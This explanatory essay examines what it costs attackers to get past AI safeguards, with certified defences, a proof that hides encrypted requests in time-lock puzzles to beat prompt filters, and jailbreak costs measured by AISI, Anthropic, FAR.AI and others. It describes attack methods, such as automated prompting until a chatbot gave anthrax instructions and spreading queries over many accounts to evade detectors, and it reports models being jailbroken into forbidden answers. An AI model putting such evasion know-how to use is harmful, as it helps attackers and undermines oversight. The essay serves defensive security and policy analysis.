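A tester can only report that he failed to break a defence, whereas a proof can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the best-known proof of this kind in 2019, for a technique called randomized smoothing. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ the probability of the most common answer and *p*₂ the probability of the runner-up. No change to the image smaller than

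*R* = (*σ*/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. To get the size of a change, square the change in each brightness value, add up the squares and take the square root.

The guarantee works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The new cloud overlaps most of the old one, so the vote cannot change much. Suppose *σ* is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the vote is 99 percent cat and 1 percent guacamole. Then *R* = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. No attacker can change the result from cat to guacamole with a smaller change to the image, however much computing power he has.

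This guarantee is an exception to the premise that enough resources will break anything, but a narrow one, like the one-time pad. Turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, which is a change of size √3, or about 1.73, and outside the guarantee. A sticker or a slight rotation usually falls outside it too. The defender has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. It also applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49 percent of images against changes of size up to 0.5.

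Guarantees are harder to give for language models, because a jailbreak can reword the whole request and no one has a measure of distance that captures which rewordings are dangerous. It is also unclear what a guarantee should promise. Carlini says he does not know how to write a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for a bomb and 0 otherwise.

Some defences use a filter that reads each prompt and blocks the harmful ones. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no such filter can work if it runs much faster than the model.

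The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n*, then asks for the result of squaring a number *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. With the primes 7 and 11, *n* is 77. A solver who starts from 2 and squares ten times gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker, who knows the primes, divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates the answer directly as 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle the primes and *t* are very large. Cryptographers believe that a solver without the primes then has to do every squaring in order, and that extra computers would not help.

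In the proof, the attacker encrypts a forbidden request with the answer to such a puzzle, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but the filter does not have time to solve it and cannot tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is plausible but unproven, and that innocent prompts vary enough to hide a message. Above all, it assumes a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds in them, which nobody trains a chatbot to do. Ball and colleagues concede that such a model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real before, citing the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. They also prove versions of the result that defeat slower and more powerful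 filters, but in these the model cooperates with the attacker through a key, much as it would with an undetectable backdoor.

For filters that check outputs, they prove that, given any model, someone could construct a second model and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's safe ones. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The result does not apply where harm is easy to recognise, because a filter is then easy to build.

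The theorems of Ball and colleagues support the claim that no fast prompt filter protects every possible model, which is weaker than their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The theorems leave open whether a filter can protect a particular model trained in the usual way. A defender could also build safeguards that inspect the model's internal workings, or use a filter as powerful as the model, though he would then have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.

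### The comparison with ciphers

The work factor in the attacker-resources view comes from cryptography, but no defence for models has one like a cipher's. An attacker who tests a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key. A defender who wants more protection can switch to 256-bit keys. This squares the number of keys the attacker has to search, but in AES, the most widely used cipher, it only raises the number of times the computer scrambles each block of data from 10 to 14.

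Defenders of models give up much more for much less protection. In the experiments by Eykholt and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy by ten points and raised the average number of queries in a successful attack from about 7 to about 21, for an attacker with full access to the model. With randomized smoothing, the computation the defender needs can grow steeply. To guarantee an answer against changes of up to 3.8*σ* with 99.9 percent confidence, the defender has to classify at least 95,000 noisy copies of a single image. Extending the guarantee to 5*σ*, an increase of less than a third, takes about 24 million copies. The defender can use more noise instead, but the classifier then makes more mistakes.

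Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)* that training a model takes hours or days, while finding an input that fools it takes seconds. They call a model broken if improving it takes more resources than defeating it, and they found a common type of image classifier hopelessly insecure by this standard. The standard is a good guide to who will win a long contest, but it does not show whether a particular attacker has the resources to attack today, because that depends on what the attacker must spend and not on what the owner must.

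Nasr and colleagues take a stricter view, that a defence is not secure in the cryptographer's sense if someone can overcome it by running a cluster of ordinary processors for 24 hours. They therefore set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power, and test whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break. Athalye and colleagues took the same position on image defences in 2018.

Nobody has proved that AES has no shortcut, so the ten billion billion years is only an upper bound on the time an attacker needs, based on the best known method. Estimates from testing models are upper bounds in the same way. But cryptographers have attacked AES for a quarter of a century and barely weakened it, while several of the 12 language model defences were broken in the year they came out. A defender can reasonably trust the estimate for AES for decades, far longer than an estimate for a model.

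The objection shows that models lack cryptographic security, but a defence that can be defeated with finite resources can still be useful, because most attackers have limited resources. Eykholt and colleagues criticise their field for assuming otherwise. They examine a published attack on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. Even the version with partial information required the attacker, a doctor or nurse, to know of nearly 25,000 of a week's access requests. A doctor who worked all seven days would see about 140. They also cite a study of a real system for detecting phishing pages, in which the attackers blurred or cropped images and misspelled words, and used none of the methods from the academic literature.

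Attackers also have to avoid being noticed. When Eykholt and colleagues added a detector that looked for suspiciously similar queries, it caught the attacker in 93 of 100 trials. An attacker who sent 35 rounds of innocent queries between his real ones succeeded in 25 trials, and one who sent more than that succeeded in nearly all of them. The detector left the model vulnerable, but it forced the attacker to send many more queries and to guess how far back it looked. The experiment involved only one user, and an attacker with many accounts could spread his queries among them.

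The contest run by Nasr and colleagues shows that a broken defence can still force attackers to make more attempts. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1 percent of submissions succeeded without the defence MELON and 0.4 percent with it. If each submission were an independent try, the expected number of submissions needed for a success would rise from 9 to 250. But on one setting of GPT-5, the success rate rose slightly with MELON, from 1.9 to 2.4 percent, so a buyer could not count on it to make attacks harder everywhere.

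Kurakin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the attacker's resources matter, because they varied the strength of the attacker. Within 150 tries, attackers running on three weaker Gemini models failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios. In a separate comparison, attackers running on the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 succeeded in about 3 percent of scenarios. Argon itself, used as the attacker, succeeded in 13 percent. A model can therefore become easier to break without any change to the model itself. Attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in 73 scenarios when the attacker ran on the same model, but in only 34 when it ran on Argon.

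## What it costs to get past a language model's safeguards

Researchers have measured the resources needed to jailbreak language models in hours of expert work, dollars spent on queries, and computation. Most of their figures are for universal jailbreaks, which work across a broad set of harmful requests. Someone who wanted to build a weapon would have many questions, so a jailbreak that worked for only one of them would be of little help.

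### Hours of expert work

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests the safeguards of leading models by attacking them, often in partnership with their developers. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by December 2025. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

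AISI's experts took 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse requests on one model, and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later. AISI credits the improvement to safeguards that several companies had added, including better refusal training, classifiers that monitor conversations in real time, and faster fixes for the universal jailbreaks that testers find.

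The two times measure different kinds of work, because the testers used an already public attack on the first model but had to invent one for the second. The 10 minutes leave out the work of finding the public attack. Blocking known attacks is a real improvement, since attackers can no longer rely on a ready-made method, but the 40-fold figure does not mean that inventing an attack became 40 times harder. The figure is also based on only two models. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts did.

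Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gave more times in a talk. They vary as much within a single year as between the two models above. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls time "a pretty rough metric", and his figures are approximate:

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, different topics | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |

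Companies differ in how hard their safeguards are to get past, mostly because of how much each has invested in them and which products it puts the best ones on, and much less because of how capable the models are. Topics differ too, because companies build some safeguards, such as extra classifiers, for one topic only. Biological weapons are also easier to guard against than many other topics, because few people have a harmless reason to ask the most dangerous questions about them. A question about breaking into a computer, by contrast, may well come from the person whose job is to protect it.

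The resources an attacker needs also depend on their access to the model. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer cannot repair copies already downloaded. AISI's experts broke the safeguards of open-weight models much faster than those of well-defended closed models, though they broke those of some closed models about as quickly. Customers who can fine-tune a closed model, or use it without some of its safeguards, may also find weaknesses that are hard to fix.

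A model therefore has no single jailbreak time. Its developer might report five hours and a critic ten minutes, both truthfully. Davies thinks this is partly why company documents and social media posts give such different impressions of how hard jailbreaking is.

Davies's team at AISI got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, shortly before reporters visited in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. The 10 minutes Davies gave for topics other than biology are a better comparison than the 7 hours from 2025, which were for biology. By that comparison OpenAI's safeguards look much stronger than those of the earlier model, although the models may come from different companies and the article does not explain what counted as success.

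The reporters also watched the team get instructions for making anthrax from another chatbot, which they agreed not to name. After it refused, the testers ran a program that sent it thousands of prompts until it produced the instructions. With such a program, an expert in 2026 can make far more attempts in an hour than by typing prompts by hand. As attackers automate their work, defenders have to improve just to keep the number of expert hours an attack takes the same.

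### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

The largest published counts of hours spent trying to get past a safeguard come from tests of Constitutional Classifiers, which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025. The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of the kinds of content the system should allow or block. A language model uses the list to write large numbers of example requests and answers, some disguised the way an attacker might disguise them. Anthropic trains two classifiers on these examples. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

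Anthropic first tested a prototype in private and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused so many harmless requests that Anthropic could not have sold it.

The next version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent in an automated test. It was also practical, refusing an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and making the model 23.7 percent more expensive to run. Anthropic opened a demonstration of it to the public for a week in February 2025, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Four of them completed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

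The 3,700 hours spent to find one universal jailbreak is more than 500 times AISI's 7 hours, but the next attacker would not necessarily need that long. The total counts everyone who took part, including beginners and people who tried the same ideas, and the person who succeeded spent only a small part of it. It is more useful to a company that expects many attackers, because it shows how soon one of them might succeed, which in this case took a week.

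The unclaimed $15,000 reward doesn't measure the cost of a jailbreak either. An expert who thought he had a 5 percent chance of winning it would expect to earn 0.05 × $15,000 = $750 and might reasonably stop after a day, while an attacker with a more valuable use for the jailbreak would keep trying.

In 2026 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic published a new version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The old output classifier read answers without the questions, so a harmful answer could look harmless out of context. The new one reads both together. To save computation, a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation. The system also uses simple detectors that monitor the model's internal activity. It takes a fortieth of the computation needed to run the new question-and-answer classifier on every exchange, and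 it refuses 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system, and no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. This is weaker evidence of progress than it seems, because even at the old rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, testers would have had about a 63 percent chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The savings are much better established than the gain in security, and they matter to the attacker-resources view because it depends on affordable defences.

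### Dollars per jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, put the cost of jailbreaks in dollars in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026). The researchers started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of which they adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations on the flagship models of four companies: SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

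The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each combination on 8 requests per field. If it worked on at least half of these, they tried it on 24 other requests, and if it worked on at least half of those too, they ran it on all 72. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in a field.

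Researchers found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok, at an average cost of about $58, and 18 for Gemini, at an average of about $278. They found none for Claude or GPT.

To get these averages they divided the amount they spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found for it. Multiplying back gives the approximate totals:

Grok: 63 × $58 ≈ $3,650

Gemini: 18 × $278 ≈ $5,000

Averaged over the 1,000 combinations tried, each test cost about $3.65 on Grok and $5 on Gemini. On Grok, 6.3 percent of the combinations worked, so the average cost per success was $3.65 / 0.063, or $58. On Gemini, 1.8 percent worked, so it was $5 / 0.018, or $278. This is the *c*/*p* formula for an attacker who keeps trying until something works. The Gemini figure is based on only 18 successes, so with sampling error alone, the true average could be anywhere from about $180 to $440.

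Skill makes a large difference. One experienced red-teamer built another 500 combinations from the same building blocks. Of these, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini, while Claude and GPT withstood all 500. At those rates, an attacker with similar experience would need an average of 1.3 tries for Grok and 2.2 for Gemini.

Timm and colleagues also made a second estimate, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop when he finds it. They imagine someone who screens each combination on 8 requests, and tests the promising ones on up to 103 to make sure they are reliable. The expected cost is

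*a* × *r* × *n* × *d*

where *a* is the price of a request, *r* is the average number of requests spent on a combination, *n* is the expected number of combinations tried before one works, and *d* is a correction for near-duplicates.

Suppose a request costs 10 cents and a tenth of the combinations pass the screen. The attacker then sends 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per combination on average, which costs $1.75. If one combination in 50 works, he can expect to spend $87.50. If the successes are similar enough that *d* is 1.5, the estimate rises to about $131.

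The correction is questionable. An attacker who draws at random from this collection will find a working combination just as quickly whether or not the working ones are similar. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different collection, which might lack the one idea that all the successes depend on.

The second method gave these estimates:

| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
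|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the cost of getting past Grok's cyber safeguards as $24, while the table gives $206. Both figures come from the same experiment, and the $24 is the simple average. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind their second method, the dollar amounts changed but the order of the models did not. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any of the prices.

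The announcement also wrongly claims that $58 was enough for an attack that got harmful information out of Grok in every field. A jailbreak had to work in only one field to count, and none of the combinations was universal for biology on Grok.

Even the biology result is uncertain, because it relies on AI models to judge whether each answer was harmful. When checked against human judgements, these models rarely counted a failed jailbreak as a success, but they missed 24 percent of real jailbreaks overall and 33 percent in biology. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only 67 percent and fail the 75 percent test. The misses cannot have been spread that evenly, because ten of the red-teamer's combinations passed in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. But some of the attacks that fell short on Grok 4.5 and Gemini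 may have worked more often than their scores indicate.

### Why finding nothing gives only a lower bound

Nobody paid $14,200 for a jailbreak of Claude or GPT. The figure comes from a statistical argument about a search that found nothing.

Suppose a share *p* of all possible combinations would work on a model. The chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 0.003. So if more than 3 combinations in 1,000 worked, a test of this size would have had a better than 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Timm and colleagues used this limit to calculate what the search would cost if about three of the tested combinations had worked.

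The result is a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less. At a success rate of 3 in 1,000, an attacker has a 26 percent chance of finding a jailbreak within the first 100 tries. At that rate, 100 million combinations would include 300,000 jailbreaks, so many could remain to be found. The bound is the same for every model on which the search failed, regardless of what the developer charges for queries, so it reflects the size of the experiment more than the strength of any one model's safeguards.

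The bound applies only to attackers who search in this way. All 67 building blocks are static, meaning the attacker fixes the prompts in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's replies, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break most of the 12 defences they tested, so results from static attacks are weak evidence of the resources an adaptive attacker would need.

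AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone has found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. It also reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for a narrow set of hacking requests. A jailbreak that narrow could be dangerous without coming near FAR.AI's 75 percent threshold.

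Companies have released new models since the July tests. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust", but that description cannot be compared with FAR.AI's prices. The company Gray Swan has launched a tracker that covers later models. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. If so, a test that allows only a few tries will make these safeguards look stronger than they are against a patient attacker.

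### Computation

Most papers on jailbreaks report a success rate after a fixed number of tries, which ignores differences in how much computation each try takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the arithmetic operations an attack uses. Running a model takes about 2*NL* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *L* is the number of tokens, because the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. A model with 7 billion weights therefore uses about 3.5 trillion operations to process 250 tokens.

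Researchers compared three kinds of attack. A template attack inserts the request into a prewritten prompt, chosen at random, that disguises it. In a rewriting attack, a second model revises the prompt after each failure. A gradient attack uses the target model's weights to choose characters to add to the request. It tests 128 candidates at every step, so it takes much more computation than the other two.

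A risk-compute curve for each attack shows how the share of requests on which it has succeeded rises with the average computation used per request. The main measure, compute-to-50%-risk, is the average computation at which this share first reaches half. Suppose each try uses 10 trillion operations, and the attack succeeds on 30 percent of requests at the first try and 55 percent by the second. Only the 70 percent that failed need a second try, so the model's compute-to-50%-risk is 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17 trillion operations.

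These are the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, in trillions of operations:

| Weights | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the cost rose 20-fold for the gradient attack but only 2.8-fold for the template attack. A defender who tested only the gradient attack would badly overestimate how much harder the largest model is to attack. An attacker who can choose will use templates, which still worked on 94 percent of requests to the largest model within ten tries.

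Even the 20-fold rise is mostly due to model size. The largest model has about 15 times as many weights as the smallest, so each step of the gradient attack takes about 15 times as much computation. Larger models were somewhat more resistant, with the success rate after ten steps falling from 99 to 73 percent, but the attack needed only about a third more steps. For the template attack, the effects of size and resistance are harder to separate because the total also includes computation by a judge model that stayed the same size.

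Further training sometimes reduced the computation needed to attack a model. Tulu 3, another open model, comes in versions from successive stages of training. After the first stage, which used example answers, the template attack needed 52 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests. This fell to 41 trillion after the next stage and 26 trillion after the last. A version of Qwen3 with extra safety training held up slightly better against templates but worse against the gradient attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because its safety training used attacks written in ordinary language. The computation needed for a template attack on this version also varied about fivefold by topic, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least.

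More computation does not always help the attacker. When the researchers developed gradient attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and used them on the larger Qwen3-8B, the success rate rose quickly and then levelled off at about 15 percent. However, they stopped every attack after ten steps, so a cost they list as infinite means only that ten steps were not enough. They also used small models, relied on an AI judge, and did not adapt their attacks to particular defences.

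All of these attacks require very few resources in absolute terms. A full run of the gradient attack on 200 requests took at most about 10 hours on a single graphics processor, or 3 minutes per request. Making an attack 20 times more expensive does little to deter anyone if it still takes only a few minutes of rented computer time.

Some developers of new defences have started to consider the attacker's effort too. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small model to look for signs of manipulation over a whole conversation. They cut the average success rate of multi-turn attacks from 74.9 to 14.5 percent, and claim that each success also took significantly more effort.

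### What each unit leaves out

Measuring an attack in hours leaves out the attacker's skill and equipment. An AISI expert who spends seven hours on a jailbreak also draws on years of practice and a collection of earlier attacks. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. At 1,800 working hours a year, the top salary comes to $108 an hour, so a 7-hour jailbreak costs about $760 in wages and a 10-minute one about $18. An organisation that already employs such an expert can afford either, but for a criminal who has to find and recruit one, the wage is probably the smallest part of the cost.

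The $760 is also far below FAR.AI's $14,200. The two figures come from different models and tests, so they don't conflict. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat the cost of a random search as the cost to a skilled attacker, who may get in for much less.

FAR.AI's dollar figures cover only the queries. They exclude the risk of detection and the salaries of the people who built the toolkit, and Timm and colleagues warn that the prices apply only to an attacker who already has it. The company that runs the model may close the account of an attacker who sends thousands of questions about explosives, and may report him to the police. For some attackers, this risk would matter more than the price of the queries.

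Measuring an attack by the computation it uses gives a figure that does not change with wages, exchange rates or hardware prices, but it leaves out human labor. An expert may need a week to think of a new way to disguise a request, which then takes almost no computation to use, so counting only computation makes the attack look almost effortless. Outsiders also cannot count the operations inside a closed model whose size is secret, and an attacker on such a model pays the company's price per token, regardless of how much computation each token takes.

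None of the three units measures what the attacker gains. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. AISI cautions that a model's willingness to answer does not show whether a novice could use the information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating scale for jailbreaks used in cyberattacks that is meant to measure this gain. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale rates a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The first score carries the most weight. A jailbreak that only helps an attacker knock a website offline adds little, for example, because he can already hire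 people to do it.

If several models can give an attacker the help he wants, he will use the one that is easiest to break. By FAR.AI's estimates, someone looking for help with explosives would pay $164 to get past Grok's safeguards, and he would not have to deal with Claude's stronger ones. A company that strengthens its own safeguards may therefore only send attackers to other models.

Stronger safeguards make a difference when the best-defended model can do something other models cannot. AISI points out that this advantage is temporary, because the cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly, and someone will eventually release an equally capable model with weak safeguards or none. Until then, governments and companies can prepare for what the model can do.

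## Attacks that are costly to find and cheap to repeat

An expert who spends seven hours finding a jailbreak only has to find it once. He can then reuse it for the price of the queries, or give it to people who could never have found it themselves. Harm comes from using attacks, so making them harder to find reduces harm only if people then use them less.

### Fixed and marginal cost

Let *F* be the fixed cost of an attack, which the attacker pays once to find it, and *m* the marginal cost, which he pays every time he uses it. (In the earlier formula for when an attack pays, *F* stood for the expected penalty.) Over *n* uses, the average cost per use is

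*F*/*n* + *m*

Suppose an expert whose time is worth $100 an hour finds a jailbreak in seven hours, and each use costs 50 cents in queries. Using it once would cost him $700.50. Over a thousand uses, the average cost would fall to $1.20, made up of 70 cents for his time and 50 cents for queries. If each use earned him $20, he would lose about $680 on a single use but make $18,800 on a thousand.

If the company makes the jailbreak ten times harder to find, so that the search takes 70 hours, the average cost per use over a thousand uses is $7.50, and the attacker still makes a profit. The company would do better to keep the search time at seven hours and add $20 to the cost of each use, perhaps by forcing the attacker to open a new account every time. It could also block the jailbreak after 30 uses, when the average cost is still $23.83.

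The average matters only to whoever put resources into the search. Someone who copies a published jailbreak, as AISI's testers did for their 10-minute result, incurs none of *F* and compares his gain with *m* alone. The expert hours needed to find a jailbreak are an obstacle to someone who cannot find a ready-made one for his own use.

### Months of work, then $330

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* made public an automated attack that had taken months to develop. Running the attack then cost about $330 in queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and $210 against the classifier that screens inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5.

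Even the $330 is a fixed cost, because it paid for a universal jailbreak that an attacker could reuse on new questions. The attacker spends months on development once, then a few hundred dollars on each new target. If a company retrains its classifier and the jailbreak stops working, the attacker has to spend only the few hundred dollars again. UK AISI warns that better classifiers alone may therefore be a poor defence.

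The $330 query cost excludes most of the labour. AISI withheld the code and some details, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with AISI's help. Assuming four 40-hour weeks at $108 an hour, the top AISI salary mentioned earlier, the wages come to about $17,000, more than 50 times the query cost.

It also leaves out the risk of detection. The attack took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, and set off many flags. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) note in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that they attacked GPT-5 from accounts OpenAI had exempted from bans, and that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned. They recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns across many queries as well as judging each exchange separately.

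If the classifier flagged half of the 800,000 queries and the company closed an account after 100 flags, the attacker would go through 4,000 accounts. At $5 each, he would pay $20,000 for accounts and $210 for queries. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an estimate of the attack's cost that counts only queries can be far too low. The company might also stop the attack altogether if it noticed that the accounts were being used together.

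Bans and monitoring work best while an attacker is still searching for a jailbreak. Once the attacker finds one that the classifier misses, using it or a copy of it sets off few flags.

Monitoring also burdens the defender. In a statement reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), Anthropic said it had aimed to make universal jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 "very expensive to produce" and to detect and shut down any that succeeded. To do this, it keeps customers' data for 30 days, a policy it says has real costs with customers.

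As Davies and colleagues acknowledge, Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who have smaller budgets and would struggle to build this attack. The AISI result therefore does not show that the classifiers fail at their intended job. That argument would no longer hold if someone released a finished tool, because unskilled attackers could then skip the months of development.

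### How fast companies patch

Attackers who share a jailbreak spread the one-time effort of finding it over more uses, but they also make the company more likely to hear of it and block it. How much a patch helps depends on how many times people use the jailbreak before it is patched.

The most detailed public case is Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers found a way to get past its safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. By the time Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests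 more often during routine programming.

This is weak evidence of how fast companies normally patch, because the model was offline and a government was waiting for the fix. Also, the 99 percent figure is for the technique in Amazon's report, and an attacker would try variations.

OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a user's session. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found them by combining ordinary software bugs with a hijacking of the agent. Anthropic considers software flaws generally easier to patch than jailbreaks.

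In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Unlike Amazon and CAISI, which could expect a company to listen to them, he received only an automated response, according to an article he wrote with Adam Gleave of FAR.AI in AI Frontiers. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18 percent explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

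Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to collect reports of jailbreaks and publish how long each model's developer takes to fix them. Without these figures, outsiders cannot estimate how many times attackers use a jailbreak before it stops working.

### Bounties as a price

Some companies pay people who report jailbreaks. A bounty can raise the price criminals pay, because a finder who cares only about money will not sell for less than the company offers. But a jailbreak is information, so a dishonest finder can sell it to several criminals first and claim the bounty afterwards.

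Many participants probably had motives besides money, such as curiosity or reputation. Anthropic's unclaimed $15,000 reward would have come to at most $5 for each hour they spent on its prototype classifiers.

Anthropic confirmed that the AISI attack would have met the bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. Someone who already had the finished program could have earned up to $15,000 for $330 in queries, so the bounty might have drawn a report from them. Someone starting from nothing would also have had to pay for two months of research, which costs about $35,000 at $108 an hour, so the bounty gave them no reason to start.

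The terms of a bounty matter as well as the payment. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their bounties for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks to sign confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 allows such warnings and requires no confidentiality agreement, but it pays nothing.

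### Switching to another model

An attacker whose jailbreak stops working can move to a model with weaker safeguards, and FAR.AI's prices suggest that he should. In the Fable 5 case, he would have lost nothing by moving. When Anthropic tested less capable models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others can check it by running the same requests.

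Guarding the most capable model also helps only temporarily, because other models and tools catch up. Anthropic illustrates this in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks used in hacking, with the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious if no other tool could find the flaw. The same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

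The reply is that a delay is still useful. AISI calls it an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders know of or anticipate an ability and when malicious people can use it in practice. In December 2025, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), CAISI later found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, was about eight months behind on hacking.

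The buffer can last no longer than the lag. If someone jailbreaks the leading model in its second week, the buffer ends then for that person and anyone they share the jailbreak with, so expert hours and fast patches matter most during these months.

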